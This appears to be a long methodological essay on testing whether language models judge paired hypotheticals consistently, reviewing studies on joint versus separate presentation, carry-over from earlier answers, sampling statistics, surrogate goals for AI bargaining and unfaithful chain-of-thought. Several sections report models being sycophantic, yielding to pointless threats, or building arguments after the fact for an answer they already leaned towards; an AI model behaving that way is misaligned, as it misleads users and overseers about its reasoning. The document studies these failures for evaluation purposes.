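All four models did better on ordinary pairs when they saw the answers together and worse on adversarial pairs. Some of the advantage on ordinary pairs may come from avoiding ties, since two answers judged separately can easily get the same score on a coarse scale. GPT-4o lost only two points on the adversarial pairs, so stronger models may be less vulnerable, though four models from 2023 and 2024 are too few to establish a trend.

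Jeong and colleagues suggest that a direct comparison draws attention to superficial qualities, much as an interviewer choosing between two candidates may favour the more fluent speaker over the better engineer. They also read the explanations behind 100 wrong pairwise verdicts. In 64 of them, the model had correctly described the worse answer's flaws but chosen it anyway.

The proposed remedy, PREPAIR, has the model first write an assessment of each answer without seeing the other. The model then receives both answers with both assessments and picks the better answer. On the adversarial pairs, this raised the accuracy of pairwise judging by an average of about 11 percentage points across six models. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose from 36% to 54%, while GPT-4o's hardly changed.

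In a variant of PREPAIR, the model wrote the same kind of assessments with both answers in view. This helped less than PREPAIR in five of the six models and equally in GPT-4o. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from assessing each answer in isolation rather than from writing more before deciding. On ordinary pairs, PREPAIR scored within about three points of plain pairwise judging.

A tester could adapt this method to paired hypotheticals by collecting a verdict on each employee in a fresh context before asking the model to compare the cases. The comparison would show whether the model identifies them as alike, without affecting the earlier verdicts.

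### Are joint answers more considered?

One possible defence of joint presentation is that it shows the model's considered judgement. A model given both Daniel and Danielle has more information, so it can detect and correct a bias that it might miss when given only one. On this view, the separate answers are first impressions, and it would be unfair to judge the model by them.

Comparison sometimes improves a judgement. It helps most when the cases differ in a relevant feature and the judge knows which way that feature should count but has no standard for judging it alone. Most buyers, for example, know that less distortion in a CD player is better but cannot tell whether a given level is low. A model with no information about a shop's usual penalties may have the same difficulty with the size of a theft. Comparison can also expose a double standard. A respondent who wanted Russia to admit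 American reporters, and then realised that Russian reporters deserved the same, had arguably thought the matter through better than one who never heard the other question.

The same process causes trouble when the feature that stands out is irrelevant or superficial. Fluent writing misled the judges in the adversarial pairs, and models' ratings of two American dialects generally differed more when the models saw the tweets side by side. A rule that covers both cases can also be the wrong rule, such as one that bans both a baseball cap and a hijab. A rule of equal treatment does not determine what the treatment should be. In the reporters experiment, some respondents seem to have become even-handed by refusing access to the Americans as well.

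Answers can be more consistent without being more accurate. The joint ratings of wins and losses were almost proportional to the sums, but Marks and Vollberg point out that people do not experience money that way. A model that rated wins and losses in proportion to their size would be a poor guide to how its users feel about them.

But even if comparison always improved the answers, joint presentation would not measure how a model judges a case alone. Suppose a shop sells only the 20-disc CD player, and its customers do not know the usual range of distortion. Students in that position would pay $256 on average, while those who could compare it with the clearer player would pay $204. The $204 valuation may well be better informed, but it is the wrong figure for predicting what the shop's customers will pay.

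The manager with one employee is in the same position as those customers. If the model gives better advice when it can compare two employees, that is a reason to give it something to compare with, such as a similar past case or the shop's written policy on theft. The information about the range gave the students who saw only one CD player something to compare it with. The tester would add the same past case or policy to both prompts and still ask about Daniel and Danielle in separate contexts.

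## How an earlier answer shapes a later one

When a manager asks a model about Daniel and then about Danielle, the model's verdict on Daniel can influence its verdict on Danielle, apart from any effect of comparing their cases. People rarely reverse themselves from one sentence to the next, so a model trained on human writing will probably assign a higher probability to an answer that matches the one already in its context.

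An earlier reply can affect a later one in at least three ways. The model can repeat its verdict, answering "dismiss" again regardless of the grounds. It can apply an earlier reason, such as "theft destroys trust whatever the amount", to the new case. Over a longer conversation, the pattern of earlier verdicts can also influence its answers, so that a series of dismissals affects the next decision even if no earlier case resembles it.

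The cases of Daniel and Danielle are too alike to show whether the model is repeating a verdict or a reason, because either would lead to the same answer. Suppose instead that the model advised dismissing Daniel because he had stolen before, and that Danielle has a clean record. The model would advise dismissing Danielle too if it were repeating the verdict, but might advise keeping her if it were repeating the reason.

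Most managers would want an adviser to apply the same reason to both employees, but the model's reason may depend partly on chance. If a reply opens with the verdict, the model produces the reason as a continuation of it. If the reply had happened to open with "give him a warning", the model would have justified a warning, and that justification would have carried over to Danielle instead.

### Hiding or changing the first answer

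A model may give the same answer twice because it would have given that answer both times anyway, or because its first answer was visible the second time. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, separated these explanations by hiding the first answer in some conversations. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, 2,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities. A second prompt then let the model change its answer. In some conversations the first answer was visible above this prompt, and in others "xx" replaced it. The prompt also included advice, supposedly from another model, which agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was blanked out.

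Averaged over the kinds of advice, the model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% of the time when it could not. It never changed its answer when the first answer was visible and the advice was blanked out. The model's disposition was the same whether or not its first answer was hidden, so the difference between the two rates comes from what was in the transcript. Someone who tested only with the first answer visible would have overestimated how settled the answers were.

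Models were less likely to change an answer when it was shown to them as their own, so they were not simply agreeing with any text in front of them. Kumaran and colleagues also found that models gave too much weight to contradicting advice attributed to another model, compared with an ideal reasoner who knew how reliable the adviser was.

In the comparison of visible and hidden answers, the visible answer was always one the model had really given. To find out whether that matters, a tester has to insert an answer the model did not give. *CAPE* did this with a personality questionnaire of 120 statements. The tested models normally chose option (c), "neither accurate nor inaccurate", for only two or three statements. *CAPE* then altered the conversation so that (c) appeared as the model's answer to every earlier statement.

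GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo now chose (c) 30 to 35 times, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B switched to it completely. The models had almost never chosen (c) before, so their own dispositions cannot explain the change. An answer in the transcript can therefore affect later answers even if the model never gave it. The two GPT models still chose other options for most statements, which suggests that their dispositions also affected their answers.

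The history was extreme, with up to 119 identical answers in a row, and a noncommittal middle option is easy to repeat. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. The result shows that a written answer can override a disposition, but it does not establish how strongly a single verdict on Daniel would affect a current model.

A tester could measure the effect of the earlier answer directly by writing the model's reply about Daniel, regardless of what the model would have said, and then asking about Danielle. The reply would be "dismiss" in half the conversations and "warn" in the other half. Daniel's case is in the context either way, so any effect of comparing the two employees is present in both halves, and a difference in Danielle's verdicts must come from the reply. Model U, which always repeats its first verdict, would dismiss Danielle in every conversation where the reply was "dismiss"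 and in none where it was "warn". A model that ignored its earlier verdict would dismiss her equally often in both halves.

### Acting on a stated intention

The same method would work for reasons if the tester kept the verdict on Daniel fixed and changed only the explanation that follows it. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which models described their intentions before acting. Like a reason, such a description puts a general policy into the context, which the model can then follow.

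In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, the researchers gave 11 models questionnaires of this kind and tested their behaviour on four tasks:

- For risk-taking, the model played a card game and decided how many cards to turn over, knowing that some carried penalties.
- For sycophancy, the tendency to give way to other people's opinions, it answered a moral dilemma, saw a conflicting opinion and answered again.
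- For honesty, it answered factual questions, rated its confidence and then rated it again on review.
- For implicit bias, it took a text version of the Implicit Association Test, which measures how readily a person links social groups with stereotyped attributes.

Each questionnaire covered the behaviour examined in the task that followed, and came in two versions built around opposite policies. For sycophancy, one version was about relying on independent judgement and the other was about deferring when uncertain. The questionnaire and the task did not refer to each other.

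The researchers ran each model under 54 conditions, which varied the temperature, the random seed, the system prompt (the developer's instructions) and the version of the questionnaire. They did this once with the questionnaire and task in the same session and once with them in separate sessions. For each model, they then calculated the correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour across the conditions, where 1 would mean perfect tracking and 0 would mean none. The first two columns of figures below give these correlations, averaged over the models. The last two show how closely the questionnaire answers and the behaviour, respectively, matched between the two kinds of session.

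| Task | Self-report with behaviour, same session | Self-report with behaviour, separate sessions | Self-report across sessions | Behaviour across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

For sycophancy, the link between what models reported and what they did disappeared when they could no longer see the questionnaire, but for honesty most of it remained. The drop for risk-taking was too small to distinguish from chance. For implicit bias, the correlation was negative in both settings, so the more strongly a model reported an intention to avoid bias, the more stereotyped its responses tended to be. When the tasks were pooled, only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a correlation significantly above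 zero in separate sessions. The correlation for Qwen3 235B fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

The correlation between self-reports and behaviour for sycophancy could have disappeared because either one changed between sessions. The researchers attribute this to changes in behaviour. Models described their sycophancy fairly similarly in both settings (a correlation of 0.59), but there was almost no correlation between how they behaved in one setting and the other (−0.02). In three models, behaviour had a strong negative correlation across sessions, between −0.89 and −0.96. In the implicit bias test, behaviour hardly depended on the session, and its correlation with self-reports hardly changed.

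A further experiment supports this explanation. Assigning the models characters to play made their self-reports steadier across sessions in three quarters of the model-task combinations. If unsteady self-reports had been the problem, this should have restored the lost correlations. But the correlation for sycophancy rose only to 0.09, and none of the nine models that had lost their overall correlation regained it. Random variation between runs is also a poor explanation, because it would affect honesty as well as sycophancy.

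The argument is weaker for risk-taking, where self-reports had a low correlation of 0.23 and were less consistent than behaviour. The researchers nevertheless describe self-reports as highly consistent on all four tasks.

This study paired self-reports with behaviour rather than one hypothetical with another, which limits what it can show about Daniel and Danielle. A policy such as "I intend to rely on my own judgement" is more general than a verdict on one employee, so its effect on later answers may be stronger or weaker. Correlations measure whether two things rise and fall together, so they cannot be converted into a rate of matching verdicts. Moving to a separate session also removed both the questions and the model's answers. The researchers note that asking a model to evaluate a policy can act as a weak instruction to follow it, so the questionnaire's wording may have influenced behaviour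 whatever the model answered. Keeping the questions and changing the answers, as in the altered personality questionnaire, would separate the effect of the answers from that of the questions.

### A long run of verdicts

Companies that use models to check code or moderate comments often put many items through one conversation to save money. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether the earlier verdicts in such a conversation affect the next one. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for use, a comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. Each of 63 test items appeared alone and after a history of 5, 10, 20 or 50 exchanges. The verdicts in a history were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. Temkit constructed the histories, so the verdicts in them were not the models' own.

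The most common verdict on an item changed in 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history. Some of these changes will be due to chance, because each verdict rate came from only ten replies. The standardised effect was about twice as large on items where a model's verdicts had varied most in fresh contexts as on items where they had never varied. The history therefore had the most effect on borderline cases, where a tester most wants to know a model's view.

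The direction of the change is harder to establish. Temkit summarises it as a shift towards the more common verdict in the history, with a stronger effect when that verdict is "no". But the formula in the paper implies that models said "yes" more often after every kind of history, by about 11 percentage points after mostly "no", 10 after an even split and 5 after mostly "yes". The paper's examples fit the formula rather than the summary. For instance, GPT-4.1 Nano rejected the comment "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard" ten times out of ten when it appeared alone, but approved it all ten times after a history of mostly "no".

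A likely explanation is that the model compared the new case with the earlier ones. The verdicts in the history were correct, so a run of "no" was also a run of threats and hate speech, and a rude remark looks mild next to those. This contrast would make the model less likely to repeat the earlier verdict. Similarly, after a model has recommended dismissal for nine serious thefts, the run of verdicts may push it towards dismissing an employee who took a pencil, while the contrast with the thefts pushes it towards leniency. To measure the effect of the verdicts alone, a tester would have to keep the earlier cases and reverse the answers. Temkit acknowledges that histories with incorrect verdicts might have a different effect.

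Temkit also ran a smaller test in which the history consisted of the models' own answers. Three models judged all 21 items in a subject area within one conversation. In the fixed order, the clearly good items came first, then the ambiguous ones, then the clearly bad ones. The share of "no" verdicts rose from 7% near the start to 100% where the clearly bad items began. In the balanced order, which mixed items that called for "yes" with those that called for "no", the share showed no significant trend.

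Temkit takes this as evidence that a run of similar verdicts reinforces itself, but admits that the fixed order confounds this effect with the difficulty of the items. The bad items came last, so "no" would have become more common even if the model had judged each item in a fresh context. The flat trend in the balanced order is also weak evidence, since the good and bad items were spread throughout. On average, verdicts in the balanced order differed significantly from those given in fresh contexts, while verdicts in the fixed order did not, so mixing the items did not remove the influence of the conversation.

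A different control is more useful to a tester who hopes to separate two cases with unrelated questions. Temkit replaced 50 earlier judgements with 50 factual questions, such as what the capital of France is, in tests of GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B. The average shift fell from 0.30 to 0.05 for GPT-4.1 Nano, where it was no longer significant, and from 0.45 to 0.18 for Llama. The factual questions affected the next verdict much less than the earlier judgements did, but they still had some effect on Llama.

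Keeping earlier answers in view can also make a model look more stable than it is. In *CAPE*, GPT-4 Turbo took the personality questionnaire three times with the answer options in different orders. It gave the same rating all three times for 45% of statements when each statement had its own context, and for 91% when earlier answers stayed in view. But its personality profile also differed sharply from the one it had when it answered each statement alone, so the history had changed the answers as well as making them more consistent. When the researchers varied the instructions instead of the option order, agreement fell from 53% to 33% with earlier answers in view.

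*CAPE* argues for keeping the conversation history, because real conversations have one. It also reports a test in which GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo played 32 fictional characters, and the resulting profiles were compared with human ratings of those characters. Keeping the history in view slightly reduced the average error, from 6.9 to 6.5 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 6.7 to 6.4 for GPT-4 Turbo. Choosing answers at random gave an error of 8.2. Earlier answers may well help a model stay in character. Answers given with the history in view may also be the better guide to how a tutor or companion will respond over an hour with one person, but not to how a model will respond to a manager who opens a new conversation.

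### Does disagreement depend on the order?

In September 1997, Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Among people asked about Clinton first, 50% said yes for him, and among those asked about Gore first, 68% said yes for him. When each man was asked about second, 57% said yes for Clinton and 60% for Gore, so the gap shrank from 18 points to 3. Yet the share of people who gave different answers about the two men was almost the same in both orders, at 22.1% and 22.5%. Across 72 datasets, mostly from national surveys, this share was also nearly the same in both orders.

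Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, tested whether a language model shows this pattern. Write p_AB(yes, no) for the probability of answering yes to question A and then no to question B when A comes first. Write p_BA in the same way for the reverse order, again listing the answers in the order given. Then define

q = [p_AB(yes, no) + p_AB(no, yes)] − [p_BA(yes, no) + p_BA(no, yes)].

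The QQ ("quantum question") equality holds when q = 0, meaning that the two answers disagree equally often whichever question comes first. The name comes from a theory of human judgement that uses the mathematics of quantum measurement and predicts the equality exactly. If q clearly differs from zero, the standard version of that theory is wrong for the data, but a q of zero does not rule out other explanations.

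One of them is plain repetition. Suppose a model repeats its first verdict with probability r and otherwise judges the second case as if it stood alone. Let a and b be its probabilities of dismissing Daniel and Danielle when it meets each alone. If the manager asks about Daniel first, the verdicts disagree with probability

(1 − r) × [a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b].

Swapping a and b leaves this expression unchanged, so the verdicts disagree equally often whether Danielle comes first or second, and q is exactly zero. For example, if U repeats itself 80% of the time, with a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, its verdicts disagree in 13.2% of conversations in either order. But it dismisses Danielle 30% of the time when she comes first and 78% of the time when she comes second. The equality therefore holds even though the first verdict strongly affects the second.

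The equality fails when U is more likely to repeat one verdict than the other. If U repeated "dismiss" 90% of the time but "warn" only 50% of the time, its verdicts would disagree in about 8% of conversations that began with Daniel and 32% of those that began with Danielle. A tester who found such a difference could suspect this cause, but other mechanisms can also produce it.

Kang read off the model's probability of giving each answer to the first question, then wrote each possible answer into the history in turn and read off the probabilities for the second question. This method shows how the second answer depends on the first, even when the model would almost never give that first answer itself.

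Kang tested this on one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with 18 pairs of questions, most of them from old opinion polls. The equality held approximately for 5 pairs and failed for 13. For one of the 5, the model said yes to both questions 39% of the time and no to both 61% of the time in one order, but always said no to both in the other order. A tester counting matching answers would have given the model a perfect score on this pair, even though reversing the order changed the share of "yes" answers to each question by 39 points.

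Kang warns against reading much into these results because the model's answers were saturated, meaning it gave almost all the probability to one option. In 17 of the 18 pairs, more than half of the measured answers had a probability above 99%. When the model was asked to answer as a survey respondent, 7 of the 8 pairs tested that way were still saturated. With answers this close to certain, q mostly depends on whether a few of them flipped between the orders, and many different mechanisms can produce the same flips.

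Some of the flips also came only from how the answers were labelled. For 13 of the pairs, the model answered with the letters A and B, and Kang swapped which letter stood for which option. In four of those pairs, the swap alone changed whether the equality held. Kang therefore recommends checking for saturation and swapping the labels before interpreting any result of this kind. A tester who writes "dismiss" or "warn" into Daniel's case needs the same checks. If the model is already more than 99% certain to recommend dismissing Danielle, writing "dismiss" for Daniel can hardly raise that figure, so the lack of a visible effect would not mean that the model ignores its earlier verdicts.

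## Asking each case in a fresh context and measuring the difference

If the tester presents Daniel's case and Danielle's case in separate, fresh contexts, the model cannot compare the two employees or see its verdict on one while judging the other. The tester then has to work out from the two sets of replies whether the model's answer distributions differ, and by how much.

### The procedure

A test with separate contexts can follow these steps:

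1. Write many pairs of scenarios that differ only in the critical feature, and note for each pair why the feature should or should not matter.
2. Before collecting any replies, decide how many to collect, how to classify them, what figure to report and how large a gap would be worth acting on.
3. Send every request in a new conversation, with memory and personalisation switched off.
4. Use the same model version, settings, developer instructions and question for both cases, and put only one case in each request.
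5. Collect many replies for each case, alternating between the two cases.
6. Classify all the replies by the same rule, with the names and pronouns hidden.
7. Calculate the gap for each pair, then average over the pairs.

The tester alternates between the cases because a model's behaviour can change over time. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands models recommend, warns that this drift can look like random noise and that testers have to check for it. If a tester asked about Daniel on Monday and Danielle on Friday, a change in the model during the week could be mistaken for an effect of gender.

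The tester should use the settings that the manager would have, even though the replies would vary less at a temperature of zero. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of model testing, advises against changing the temperature to reduce this variation. At temperature zero a model picks the most likely token at each step, which can distort the gap between two cases when the verdict is a single word. A model that would dismiss Daniel 90% of the time and Danielle 60% of the time will then dismiss both every time, and the gap disappears. If the probabilities are 55% and 45%, the model will always dismiss Daniel and never Danielle, so a gap of 10 percentage points becomes 100.

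The guide recommends reading next-token probabilities directly where possible, which removes the need for sampling. However, many providers do not reveal these probabilities, and they are of little use when a model reasons at length before giving its verdict, because the verdict then depends on which line of reasoning it happened to write.

Classifying the replies also introduces errors. In *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025), two models labelled replies to harmful requests as refusals, partial answers or full answers, and they agreed on 89% of the replies that both labelled. If one judge classified the replies about Daniel and another classified those about Danielle, differences in how they label could create a gap. Using a single judge avoids this, and hiding the names prevents that judge from treating the two sets differently.

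Testers fix the analysis in advance because replies can be compared in many ways, including by verdict, tone, length and number of warnings. If a tester looks at twenty such measures, one will probably show a "significant" difference by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets beforehand how small a difference must be to count as practically none. It also includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. Here, testers can do the equivalent by collecting two sets of replies about Daniel and comparing them. If the method reports a difference between the two sets, something is wrong with the method.

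### Why one answer per case is not enough

Model S recommends dismissal with probability 0.6 for either employee, so its judgement is stable across the two cases. But if we sample one answer about each employee, the two answers match only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

Asking about each employee only once does not solve this, even across many pairs. Suppose a model T recommends dismissing Daniel every time and Danielle 70% of the time. Its answers match in 70% of pairs, so it looks more consistent than S, even though only T treats the two employees differently.

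The reason is that single answers can differ for two reasons. Let a and b be the probabilities of dismissing Daniel and Danielle. The probability that one answer about each will differ is

a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b = (a − b)² + a(1 − a) + b(1 − b).

The first term on the right is the squared gap, and the other two measure how much the model's answers vary when it is asked about the same employee repeatedly.

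| Model | Dismisses Daniel | Dismisses Danielle | Squared gap | Variation on Daniel | Variation on Danielle | Single answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 48% |
| T | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.21 | 30% |
| U | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 66% |

Real models vary in this way too. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. The label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. Some of these changes came from varying the temperature, but at a fixed temperature of 1.0 the label still changed for 13% to 24% of requests. Even at temperature zero it changed for 5% to 12%, partly because the judging model was inconsistent.

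The replies varied most where the right answer was least clear. For about 89% of copyright-related requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 replies shared a label, but this was true of none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Dismissing someone over 50 dollars is also a borderline decision, so a tester should expect the replies to vary.

Similar variation affects open-ended tasks. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) collected 12,000 replies from models asked to think of new uses for plastic bottles. About 11% to 34% of the variance came from differences among a model's replies to the same prompt. Published comparisons of prompts that use only one reply per prompt may reflect this noise, according to the study.

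Larsen recommends one to ten replies per request, depending on the temperature settings, but only to find the model's most common response. Measuring a gap between two cases takes more replies, because both can have the same most common response with very different probabilities. With 20 replies about each employee, the difference for S would average zero by chance alone, with a standard error of about 15 percentage points. With 100 replies about each, the standard error is about 7 points.

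### Estimating the squared gap

The obvious way to measure the gap from several replies is to subtract one dismissal rate from the other. This difference is correct on average and shows which employee fares worse. But differences in opposite directions cancel out when the tester averages over many pairs. A model that is 30 points harsher on men who steal and 30 points harsher on women who arrive late would have an average difference of zero.

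Squaring the differences keeps them from cancelling but biases the average upward. Two samples from identical distributions rarely match exactly, and every mismatch gives a positive square. With 20 replies about each employee, S would have an average squared difference of 0.024 even though its true gap is zero.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* derives a correction. Let X̄ be the share of n replies that dismiss Daniel and Ȳ the share of n replies that dismiss Danielle. For any random quantity, the average of its square equals the square of its average plus its variance. Applied to X̄ − Ȳ, this gives

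E[(X̄ − Ȳ)²] = (a − b)² + Var(X̄) + Var(Ȳ),

where E stands for the average over many repetitions of the test. The two variances simply add up because the replies come from separate contexts and are independent. The raw squared difference is therefore too large, on average, by the sum of these variances.

The tester does not know the variances but can estimate them from the replies. For yes-or-no verdicts, an unbiased estimate of Var(X̄) is X̄(1 − X̄)/(n − 1). Subtracting both estimates gives an unbiased estimate of the squared gap:

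(X̄ − Ȳ)² − X̄(1 − X̄)/(n − 1) − Ȳ(1 − Ȳ)/(n − 1).

Suppose a model dismisses Daniel in 16 of 20 replies and Danielle in 10 of 20. The rates are 0.8 and 0.5, so the squared difference is 0.3² = 0.090. The estimated variances are 0.8 × 0.2/19 = 0.0084 and 0.5 × 0.5/19 = 0.0132. The estimate is therefore 0.090 − 0.0084 − 0.0132 = 0.068.

If the model dismisses each employee in 10 of 20 replies, the squared difference is zero and the estimate is 0 − 0.0132 − 0.0132 = −0.026. The estimate can be negative even though a true squared gap cannot. When the true gap is zero, some samples differ by chance and give estimates above zero, so others must fall below zero for the estimates to average zero. The estimate is negative here because the two samples match more closely than chance would usually make them, even for a model that treats the employees identically. A negative estimate means that the test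 found no sign of a gap. Rounding it up to zero before averaging over pairs would bring back the bias.

The tester needs at least two replies per case, because with only one, n − 1 is zero and the formula cannot estimate how much the model's replies to that case vary.

The researchers worked with squared gaps because they know of no unbiased estimate of the absolute gap. The square root of the squared-gap estimate is biased too, but it can give a rough idea of scale. For example, a true squared gap of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about 3 percentage points.

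A single pair with 20 replies per case is weak evidence. If a model would dismiss either employee with probability 0.65, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as 16 dismissals against 10 in about 7% of tests.

### Averaging over many pairs

To find out how a model treats men and women in general, the tester has to average over many situations. If Z₁ to Zₖ are the estimates for k pairs, their average Z̄ is an unbiased estimate of the mean squared gap in the wider population of situations, provided that the pairs are like a random sample from it. Its standard error is

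√[ Σ(Zⱼ − Z̄)² / (k(k − 1)) ].

The invented results below are for five pairs that differ only in the employee's gender, with 20 replies per case.

| Complaint | Dismissals, man | Dismissals, woman | Estimated squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money from the till | 16 | 10 | 0.068 |
| Repeated lateness | 10 | 10 | −0.026 |
| False expenses claim | 18 | 6 | 0.344 |
| Assault on a customer | 20 | 20 | 0.000 |
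| Leaked price list | 14 | 11 | −0.002 |

The average is 0.077 and the standard error is 0.069. A range of two standard errors either way runs from below zero to about 0.21, which is consistent with anything from no gap to a typical gap of 46 points. Five pairs are clearly too few, and with so few the standard error is itself unreliable. Nearly nine tenths of the total comes from the expenses claim, so a different choice of complaints could have given a very different average.

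A tester cannot make up for a shortage of pairs by collecting more replies. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the variance that comes from the choice of questions from the variance that comes from sampling the model's answers. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that more replies per prompt reduce only the sampling part. For the plain difference in dismissal rates, averaged over k pairs with n replies per case, the variance is

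(V + W/n)/k,

where V measures how much the true gap varies between pairs and W is the average of a(1 − a) + b(1 − b). Suppose that the true gaps have a standard deviation of 0.2, so V is 0.04, and that W is 0.48, as it is for S. With a budget of 4,000 replies, a tester could use 10 pairs with 200 replies per case, which gives a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, or 100 pairs with 20 replies per case, which gives 2.5 points.

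By this formula, even more pairs with fewer replies each would do slightly better. But good pairs are hard to write, and with only two or three replies per case the tester could not conclude anything about any particular complaint. If several pairs are rewordings of one story, they should count as a single unit. Paraphrases of one question are not independent, so *A Calibrated Instrument* likewise resamples whole questions when it estimates uncertainty.

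### Threats to burn money

*Implementing surrogate goals* used the estimator to test an idea for making negotiations between AI agents safer. Suppose an AI agent acts for Bob, and Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. If the agent refuses, Alice may carry out the threat and harm Bob. Bob could give the agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal meant to attract threats. The agent would then care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending it on the adverts. Alice could threaten to burn the money instead, and if the agent refused, Bob would lose nothing.

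The idea works only if the agent gives in to both threats equally often, so paired hypotheticals are a natural way to test it. The researchers used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. Each scenario included a default threat, which would harm the target, and a surrogate threat to burn the same amount of money. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner called David buy a listing in its directory, and threatens either to pay for damaging rumours about him or to burn that sum.

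The researchers sampled 20 decisions per scenario, each time asking whether the target should give in. They compared how often the model gave in to the default threat before any intervention with how often it gave in to the surrogate threat after the intervention. When a model refused to answer, they asked again, and they dropped any scenario for which they could not collect 20 decisions.

Each scenario also included a pointless threat, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. A model that gives in to everything would treat the default and surrogate threats alike without having adopted the surrogate goal, and only its response to the pointless threat would reveal this. In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to default ones, while some models never gave in to any threat. The researchers had to add instructions about which threats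 to take seriously before the models' decisions varied enough to test.

A tester studying the theft from the till could add a similar control, such as an employee who took 50 dollars because the manager had asked her to buy supplies. If the model recommends dismissing her too, it is probably recommending dismissal for everyone.

The researchers compared three main ways of giving a model the surrogate goal:

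- A simple prompt explained the goal and asked the model to adopt it.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, taught GPT-3.5 to respond to surrogate threats as it would to default ones.
- A three-step method used separate contexts to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the matching default threat and respond to the translation.

Fine-tuning brought the responses to the two threats closest together, the three-step method did almost as well, and the simple prompt did much worse. The order of the top two is uncertain. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, and with that model the three-step method produced responses for just 55 of the 101 scenarios, because GPT-3.5 often refused to translate the threat.

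They also checked whether the interventions changed other behaviour. With fine-tuning and the three-step method, the estimated squared change in responses to default threats was negative, so there was no sign of a change. In 1,216 further scenarios where money might burn for reasons other than a threat, the three-step method changed the models' choices by at most about 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with about 9 points for fine-tuning. The simple prompt changed them by slightly over 5 points when models reasoned first and by more than 10 when they did not. Overall, the researchers favour the three-step method.

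Its last step uses a context containing only the translated threat. In David's case, the model reads that the company will spread rumours, with no mention of burning money or surrogate goals. If detection and translation are perfect, the model receives the same prompt as it would for a default threat, so its answer distribution must be the same. If all three steps shared one context, the model would still see the original threat when it decided. The researchers suggest that an explanation of surrogate goals might push the model towards writing in the style of a game theory text and reaching different conclusions. They also suggest that the model might be less willing to give in, because it could tell that carrying out the real threat would harm nobody.

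The method makes the system's responses equal by replacing one case with the other. A company could similarly change Danielle's name to Daniel before passing her case to the model. Every manager would then get advice from the same distribution, but nobody would have learned how the model responds to cases about women.

### Comparison questions asked in both directions

The employees' cases should get matching answers, but some other pairs should get opposite ones. If a model answers yes to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", its answers contradict each other.

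Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models 4,834 pairs of such questions about the sizes and locations of places, the dates of films and similar facts. They asked each question separately and collected ten replies, with the model reasoning step by step before answering yes or no. They tested 15 widely used models and one trained only to continue text.

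They flagged a pair if it met three criteria:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, so at least 15 of the 20 replies gave the same answer.
- Across all the questions of that type, such as which of two books is shorter, the share of "yes" answers was at least 5 points away from the 50% that would be correct.
- The less accurate question was the one whose correct answer went against this general leaning.

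The first criterion separates inconsistency from ignorance. A model that wrongly but firmly believes X is bigger than Y will get both questions wrong, so its accuracy will be the same on both. The other two criteria are meant to identify a systematic preference for one answer rather than an isolated mistake.

The share of flagged pairs ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget to 13.49% for GPT-4o mini. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the second-highest rate, at 7.42%. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems, but the method still applies.

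One flagged pair was about the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the river was south of the salt flat, it correctly answered no in 198 of 200 replies, typically on the grounds that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When they asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200, often on the grounds that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. Each argument looks reasonable alone, but the model applied different standards to the two questions.

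Arcuschin and colleagues believe that models often lean towards an answer before reasoning and then construct an argument for it. They acknowledge that a change in wording may instead lead a model to recall different facts. If a model recalls one release date when asked whether a film came out earlier and another when asked whether the film came out later, it could contradict itself without having favoured either answer.

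They offer two main pieces of evidence against this. In Llama 3.3 70B, they could partly predict the general leaning for a type of question from the network's internal activity before the reasoning began, although the best prediction left 33% of the variation unexplained. They also found flagged pairs in which the model used the same facts both times but changed its argument, which recall cannot explain. In the median model, these made up only 18% of flagged pairs, while 52% involved inconsistent facts and no change of argument. The researchers think the errors in this larger group are too selective to be accidents of memory, but recall remains a plausible explanation for many of them.

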